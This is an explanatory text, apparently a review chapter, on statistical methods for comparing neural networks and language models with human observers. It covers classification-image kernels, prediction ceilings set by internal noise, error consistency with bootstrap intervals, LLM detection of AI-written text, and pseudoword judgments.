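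Sampling error is another problem, especially when researchers compare the weights of several models. *JudgeProfile* (2026) analysed 19 language models that judge the quality of text, and regressed each one's overall verdicts on its judgments of 87 attributes. Even if the 19 judges had the same true weights, their estimated weights would differ. The researchers therefore simulated verdicts from judges with identical weights, fitted the regression again, and used the resulting correlations between judges as a baseline. They also compared weights estimated from two halves of the data. If the halves correlate at r, the estimated reliability of the full-data weights is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.60 gives 0.75. Both checks would work for any kernel.

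*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used natural cues to investigate why language models fail to recognise text written by AI. The study tested six base models, trained only to predict text, and the versions their developers had trained further as assistants. The models read short German chat messages, 61 written by students and 239 by AI systems. The decision variable was the difference in log probability between the answers "AI" and "human", averaged over both orders of the two options.

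Several models had a sensitivity (d′) below zero. For Gemma 3 12B after further training, d′ was −0.81, meaning that human messages tended to receive more evidence for "AI" than AI messages did. A general bias towards one answer cannot cause this, because it shifts all messages alike. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of message well, with a median d′ of 1.35, so the information was available inside the models.

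To find out what the answers followed, Laubrock used the lens model, a method from the psychology of judgment. It fits two regressions to the same set of cues, one predicting the truth and the other predicting the observer's answers. The correlation between the observer's answers and the truth is then

$$r = R_{\text{truth}}\,R_{\text{answers}}\,G + C\sqrt{(1-R_{\text{truth}}^2)(1-R_{\text{answers}}^2)}$$

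$R_{\text{truth}}$ measures how well the cues predict the truth, and $R_{\text{answers}}$ measures how well they predict the answers. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is positive if the observer uses the cues in roughly the right direction and negative if it uses them in the wrong direction. C measures any agreement that the regressions miss. If G is −0.6, $R_{\text{truth}}$ is 0.5, $R_{\text{answers}}$ is 0.7 and C is zero, the correlation between the answers and the truth is −0.21.

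With 34 properties of the messages as cues, G was between −0.49 and −0.61 for most of the models after further training. These models treated long words, adjectives, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of AI. But in these messages, the students had used more adjectives and long words, and the AI systems more verbs and adverbs. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing as formal and elaborate. OLMo 2 was an exception, with a G of +0.37 after the first stage of its further training.

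A second analysis examined 15 cues in genuine and fake hotel reviews. After further training, all the models tended to treat long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length barely correlated with genuineness (0.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most useful single cue (−0.33).

These weights show which properties correlated with the answers, but not which ones caused them. The models may have responded to long words, to the formal tone that often accompanies them, or to something Laubrock did not measure. An experimenter could test the effect of word length by writing versions of each message that differ in word length but not in tone, and assigning them at random.

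Labelled examples partly corrected the models' use of the cues. Sensitivity rose reliably in 8 of 11 model conditions when Laubrock placed 16 correctly labelled examples before each chat message, but two examples hardly helped.

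## Predicting single decisions and comparing networks with people

A kernel that looks convincing can still describe an observer badly. The direct test is to use the kernel to predict the observer's answer on each trial, with noise samples that were not used to estimate it.

### Testing a kernel on new noise

1. Set some trials aside as a test set. For a network, simply generate new noise samples.
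2. Estimate the kernel and the criterion from the remaining trials.
3. For each test trial, multiply the noise by the kernel, pixel by pixel, and add up the products. If the trial contains a signal, add the signal's contribution. Predict "yes" if the total exceeds the criterion.
4. Count how often the prediction matches the observer's answer.

Testing a kernel on the trials used to compute it would overestimate its accuracy, because the averages already include the noise from each of those trials. Suppose an observer ignores the image and tosses a coin. With m pixels and N trials, a kernel computed from the answers would still predict a fraction of about $\Phi(\sqrt{m/N})$ of them correctly. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and 1,000 trials, that is 81 percent, compared with 50 percent on new trials.

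A signal in the stimulus can also make a kernel seem better at predicting an observer's answers than it is. If an observer is right 75 percent of the time, a model that always predicts the right answer will match 75 percent of the observer's answers while ignoring the noise. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, Neri (2015) therefore compared each model with a baseline whose answers were unrelated to the noise. An experimenter can also test the kernel on noise alone, where the only baseline to beat is always predicting the observer's more frequent answer.

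### The ceiling for a noisy observer

No model of the stimulus can predict internal noise, so even a perfect one would miss some of a person's answers. In 2006 Peter Neri and Dennis Levi worked out how many. If a task has two alternatives and a double pass gives an agreement of a, the share of answers that the best possible model predicts lies between

$$a \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

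To see why, let q be the probability of the observer's more likely answer to a particular stimulus. The best model always predicts that answer and is right with probability q. The observer's two answers match with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is never larger than q because q is at least one half. The model's average success rate over stimuli is therefore at least a.

The upper limit follows from setting u = 2q − 1. The two answers match with probability $(1+u^2)/2$, so the average of u² is 2a − 1. The average of u cannot exceed the square root of the average of u², and converting u back into q gives the formula.

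At an agreement of 0.75, the ceiling lies between 0.75 and 0.85. It is 0.75 for an observer who is certain about half of the stimuli and guesses on the rest, and 0.85 for one who gives the preferred answer to each stimulus 85 percent of the time. The standard model, with normally distributed internal noise, falls in between. The table gives this model's ceiling for an unbiased observer shown noise alone.

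| Agreement | Lower limit | Ceiling with normal noise | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

People typically give the same answer to a repeated stimulus about three times in four, so a kernel that predicts 80 percent of a person's answers may do nearly as well as any model could.

Researchers sometimes treat a person's agreement with themselves on repeated stimuli as the ceiling for a model's predictions. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* (2019) fitted models to 3,000 of each person's judgments of texture boundaries, then tested them on 1,000 other stimuli that the person had judged twice. For two of the three versions of the model, the median difference between the model's agreement with the person and the person's self-agreement was only 1 to 2 percentage points.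 That is a good result, but self-agreement is the lowest value the ceiling can have, so a better model might still predict several points more.

In Neri's 2015 experiment, ten people saw two noisy patches half a second apart and chose the one that contained faint vertical stripes. Neri estimated a kernel for each person and used it as the template of a linear observer. The linear observer's agreement with that person's choices fell within the range for the best possible model.

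However, the test included noise that had also been used to estimate the kernels, because the first pass of the repeated trials went into those estimates. This overlap could have inflated the result for the pixel noise, which required estimating 4,225 weights from roughly 3,300 trials per person. It would hardly matter for two other kinds of noise, which required only 12 weights each.

### When the observer is deterministic

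A deterministic network makes the same choice whenever it receives the same noise, so its agreement and its ceiling are both 1. If a kernel predicts 80 percent of the network's choices on new noise, the errors in the other 20 percent come from the kernel, not from internal noise. Either the kernel has the wrong form, as when the network multiplies pixel values that the kernel only adds, or the experimenter has estimated its weights or criterion imprecisely.

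More training trials reduce estimation error, but they cannot correct a model that has the wrong form. For an unbiased linear network with 784 pixels, a kernel estimated from 1,000 choices should predict 73 percent of new choices, one from 10,000 choices 89 percent, and one from 100,000 choices 96 percent. If a kernel predicts 80 percent of a network's new choices whether it is estimated from 10,000 trials or 100,000, the network's choices do not follow a weighted sum of the pixels.

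When running more trials is impractical, the experimenter can estimate one kernel from the odd trials and another from the even ones. Suppose the two correlate at 0.90. The correction that *JudgeProfile* used for its weights then gives a reliability of 0.95 for the kernel from all the trials. The square root of that, 0.97, is the kernel's expected correlation with a perfectly estimated one. In white noise, two linear observers with templates this similar give different answers on about 7 percent of trials. If the estimated kernel predicts 80 percent of the network's choices, the perfectly estimated one can therefore predict at most 87 percent. At least 13 of the 20 percentage points of shortfall must then come from the model's form.

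The experimenter can then try adding a second-order kernel. If this improves predictions on new noise, interactions between pairs of pixels explain part of the shortfall. If it doesn't, the estimates of the second-order weights may be too imprecise, or the network may do something that neither kernel captures.

A kernel that predicts responses to new samples of one kind of noise may still fail on another kind. Neri's participants looked for the same stripes in four kinds of noise: independent pixels, vertical bars, mixtures of striped patches that varied in orientation, and mixtures that varied in stripe width. For each kind, the linear model passed every test, including comparisons of kernels from trials with and without the target and a search for second-order structure. But no single template could produce all four kernels. The kernel from orientation noise had a negative weight for horizontal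 stripes, whereas the kernel from pixel noise showed no such weight.

A small addition to the model explained both results. Let $m_v$ be how well the image matches a vertical template and $m_h$ how well it matches a horizontal one. The response is

$$\frac{m_v}{\sqrt{m_v^2+m_h^2}}$$

This is divisive normalization, as in Keung and colleagues' model of the click task. If $m_v$ is 3, raising $m_h$ from 0 to 4 lowers the response from 1 to 0.6. The striped patches in the orientation noise had a positive average contrast, so extra horizontal contrast usually lowered the response. In pixel noise, $m_h$ was negative as often as positive and both signs had the same effect, so the horizontal weight averaged to zero.

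### Comparing errors on the same images

Experimenters can also compare an observer with another observer instead of a kernel. Overall accuracy is a weak basis for this because two observers may be right equally often but on different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. They give people and networks the same images, record whether each answer is right or wrong, and count how often the two observers are both right or both wrong. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of such images is

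$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa (κ) calculated from whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person is right on 800 of 1,000 images and a network on 700, and their errors are independent, we expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 62 percent of the images. This share is the agreement expected by chance in kappa. The table shows three ways their errors could overlap.

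| Both right | Only person right | Only network right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 240 | 140 | 60 | 0.00 |
| 620 | 180 | 80 | 120 | 0.32 |
| 700 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0.74 |

The last row is the maximum. κ cannot reach 1 here because the accuracies differ, so the network must be wrong on at least 100 images that the person gets right. The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. If one observer calls a cat a dog and the other calls it a car, they count as consistent.

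In the largest experiment that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, ten people sorted 1,280 images into 16 categories after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. CORnet-S, a recurrent network built to resemble the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50, so the two networks made largely the same errors despite their different designs.

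### How internal noise limits error consistency

Internal noise limits κ for the same reason it limits prediction. In a task with two alternatives, a person with σ = 1 who is right 75 percent of the time would have a κ of only 0.31 between the two passes of a double-pass experiment. A network with the same decision variable and criterion but no internal noise would be right 83 percent of the time, and its κ would be 0.44 with the person and 1 with a copy of itself.

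Geirhos and colleagues were surprised that networks were more consistent with one another than people were. People's internal noise would produce some of that difference even if they all used the same strategy. Testing each person twice on the same images would show how much.

Observer noise does not explain why people agree with each other more than with networks. κ was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, even though the first comparison involves two noisy observers and the second only one. Unequal accuracy lowers κ in some conditions but does not force it close to zero. With silhouettes, people averaged 75 percent correct and networks 54 percent, which would still allow a κ of up to 0.56.

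### How certain the comparisons are

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, pointed out that researchers had usually reported κ without a confidence interval. They calculate one with the bootstrap. They draw trials at random from the original data, with replacement, until they have as many as before, then recalculate κ. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95 percent of the values as the confidence interval. If the true κ is 0.5 and both observers are right 75 percent of the time, the interval is about 0.32 wide with 160 trials, 0.20 with 400 and 0.13 with 1,000.

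They applied this to an earlier comparison of people with 52 networks on 17 kinds of distorted images. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than with the networks, but each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The overall ranking was fairly stable. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the original order and the resampled ones was 0.88, so about 94 percent of pairs kept their order. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain and behaviour of primates, the leader in consistency with people was clear, but any of the next nine networks could have been second.

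Klein and colleagues also interpreted κ using a case in which one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a fraction of the trials and otherwise responds independently. If the two have equal accuracy, κ equals that fraction. But if a person is right 75 percent of the time and a network 55 percent, copying half of the results gives a κ of 0.39 rather than 0.5. If people are right exactly half of the time, κ equals the copied fraction for networks of any accuracy.

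They recommend collecting at least 1,000 trials per observer and aiming for about 75 percent correct. These targets keep the interval narrow and the participants motivated, but the results are somewhat harder to interpret than they would be at 50 percent correct.

### The same sensitivity with different kernels

Error consistency shows whether two observers fail on the same images, but not what in the images caused the errors. *Deep networks may capture biological behavior for shallow, but not deep, empirical characterizations* (Neri, 2022) compared the kernels of people and convolutional networks on the same stimuli and tasks. In the main task, as described in *machine learning*, a summary on Neri's laboratory website, a bright bar appears in noise at one of two marked places and the observer says which. The experiments varied the contrast of the whole stimulus and the signal-to-noise ratio.

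Neri's 2018 study of people measured several properties that can be compared with a network's in such a task. Each stimulus had 13 bars, and the target was extra brightness in the middle one. Neri combined four contrasts with four signal-to-noise ratios and collected more than 600,000 trials. The ideal observer uses only the middle bar, and its d′ depends on the signal-to-noise ratio but not on contrast. As contrast fell, people's kernels became sharper, their internal noise rose, and their responses went from close to linear to clearly nonlinear.

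The website gives the most detail about LeNet-5, a small convolutional network originally designed to read digits.

| Measure | LeNet-5 compared with people |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | Closely matched across contrasts and signal-to-noise ratios |
| First-order kernel | Substantially different, especially in how it changed with contrast and signal-to-noise ratio |
| Second-order kernel | Even more different |

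An experimenter who measured only d′ would have concluded that LeNet-5 was a good model of human vision. Other common networks and detection tasks gave similar results, and pretraining the networks on another task did not remove the differences between networks and people. The networks solved the task without using the human strategy, as AlexNet did in the contour study when it classified the shape from the discs alone.

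Internal noise could explain why a human kernel differs in height from a deterministic network's, even if that difference varies with contrast, but in the standard model it could not account for a difference in the shape of the first-order kernel.

Neri built a small circuit that reproduced the human pattern and trained networks to imitate its answers to random input. The networks then acquired the detailed kernels they had lacked, which shows that they were capable of the human-like computation. Their mismatch with people must therefore come from the objective of ordinary training or from how that training proceeds.

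The website also describes an unpublished experiment with natural scenes, in which nine people completed about 130,000 trials. The target bar was either aligned with the local structure of the scene or at odds with it, and Neri computed kernels from both artificial noise and the variation in the scene itself. In these four conditions, AlexNet's kernels looked entirely unlike people's. VGG's kernels were similar to one another across the conditions, as a fixed template's would be, while those of SqueezeNet, a compact network, appeared to resemble the human ones. How closely a convolutional network's kernels resemble people's therefore depends on the network, though this comparison is based on how the kernels look.

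### Invented words

Noise in the observers also complicates comparisons in language. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on pseudowords, strings of letters that could be words but aren't. The test items came from two earlier Italian experiments, 50 from each. In one, 60 people saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and chose which of two pseudowords, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer in meaning. In the other, another 60 people matched a pseudoword to one of two real words.

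People often disagreed, but the pattern of disagreement was stable. When the researchers split the participants into two random groups, the groups' preferences for each item correlated at 0.85 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second, after correction for the smaller group size. The averages are therefore reliable. Because nobody judged an item twice, the data cannot show how consistent each person was, so they cannot separate internal noise from lasting differences between people.

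The disagreement still limits how many individual answers a model can predict. Chen and colleagues measured this disagreement as entropy, which is 0 bits when everyone chooses the same option and 1 bit when the choices split evenly. The average was 0.87 bits in both experiments, which corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29. A model that gives one fixed answer per item does best by choosing the majority's answer, so it can match at most about 71 percent of individual answers.

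| | Choosing between pseudowords | Choosing between real words |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Language models | 48.5 to 58.8 percent | 44.3 to 59.7 percent |
| fastText | 66.3 percent | 58.1 percent |
| Ceiling for fixed answers | about 71 percent | about 71 percent |

FastText is an older program that represents a string by combining numbers learned for all its short sequences of letters. When the options were pseudowords, it came close to the ceiling. Only one language model, the Italian-trained Minerva, did significantly better than chance, and only with one of two prompts. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models miss meaningful fragments because they split a string into a single set of tokens. GPT-4o, for example, splits *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, which preserves an Italian diminutive ending, but splits *silargloipe* into four pieces with no obvious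 meaning. The comparison favours fastText, however, because the experimenters had used its similarity scores to choose the items.

Fifty items are too few to establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the models are insensitive to the cue fastText uses. For choices between pseudowords, the estimated effect of the cue on agreement with people was 0.20 for fastText and 0.12 for DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-V3 estimate was not significantly different from zero, but its uncertainty range also included 0.20.

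The models' inconsistency is another possible reason for their low scores. Each model answered every item three times, and the majority answer counted. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on 32 to 60 percent of items, depending on the experiment and prompt, and o4-mini did so on 16 to 32 percent. Coin tosses would match all three times on 25 percent. On average, two runs agreed on 55 to 73 percent of items for GPT-4o and 44 to 55 percent for o4-mini, where chance is 50 percent.

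Even Minerva gave the same answer in every run on only 49 to 58 percent of items, although it always output the most probable token. Chen and colleagues attribute its relative consistency to this deterministic setting, but with identical prompts the setting would have produced the same answer every time. Something must have varied between runs, possibly the order of the options. Comparing the two options' log probabilities, averaged over both orders as in Laubrock's study, would show whether a model has a weak preference or none.
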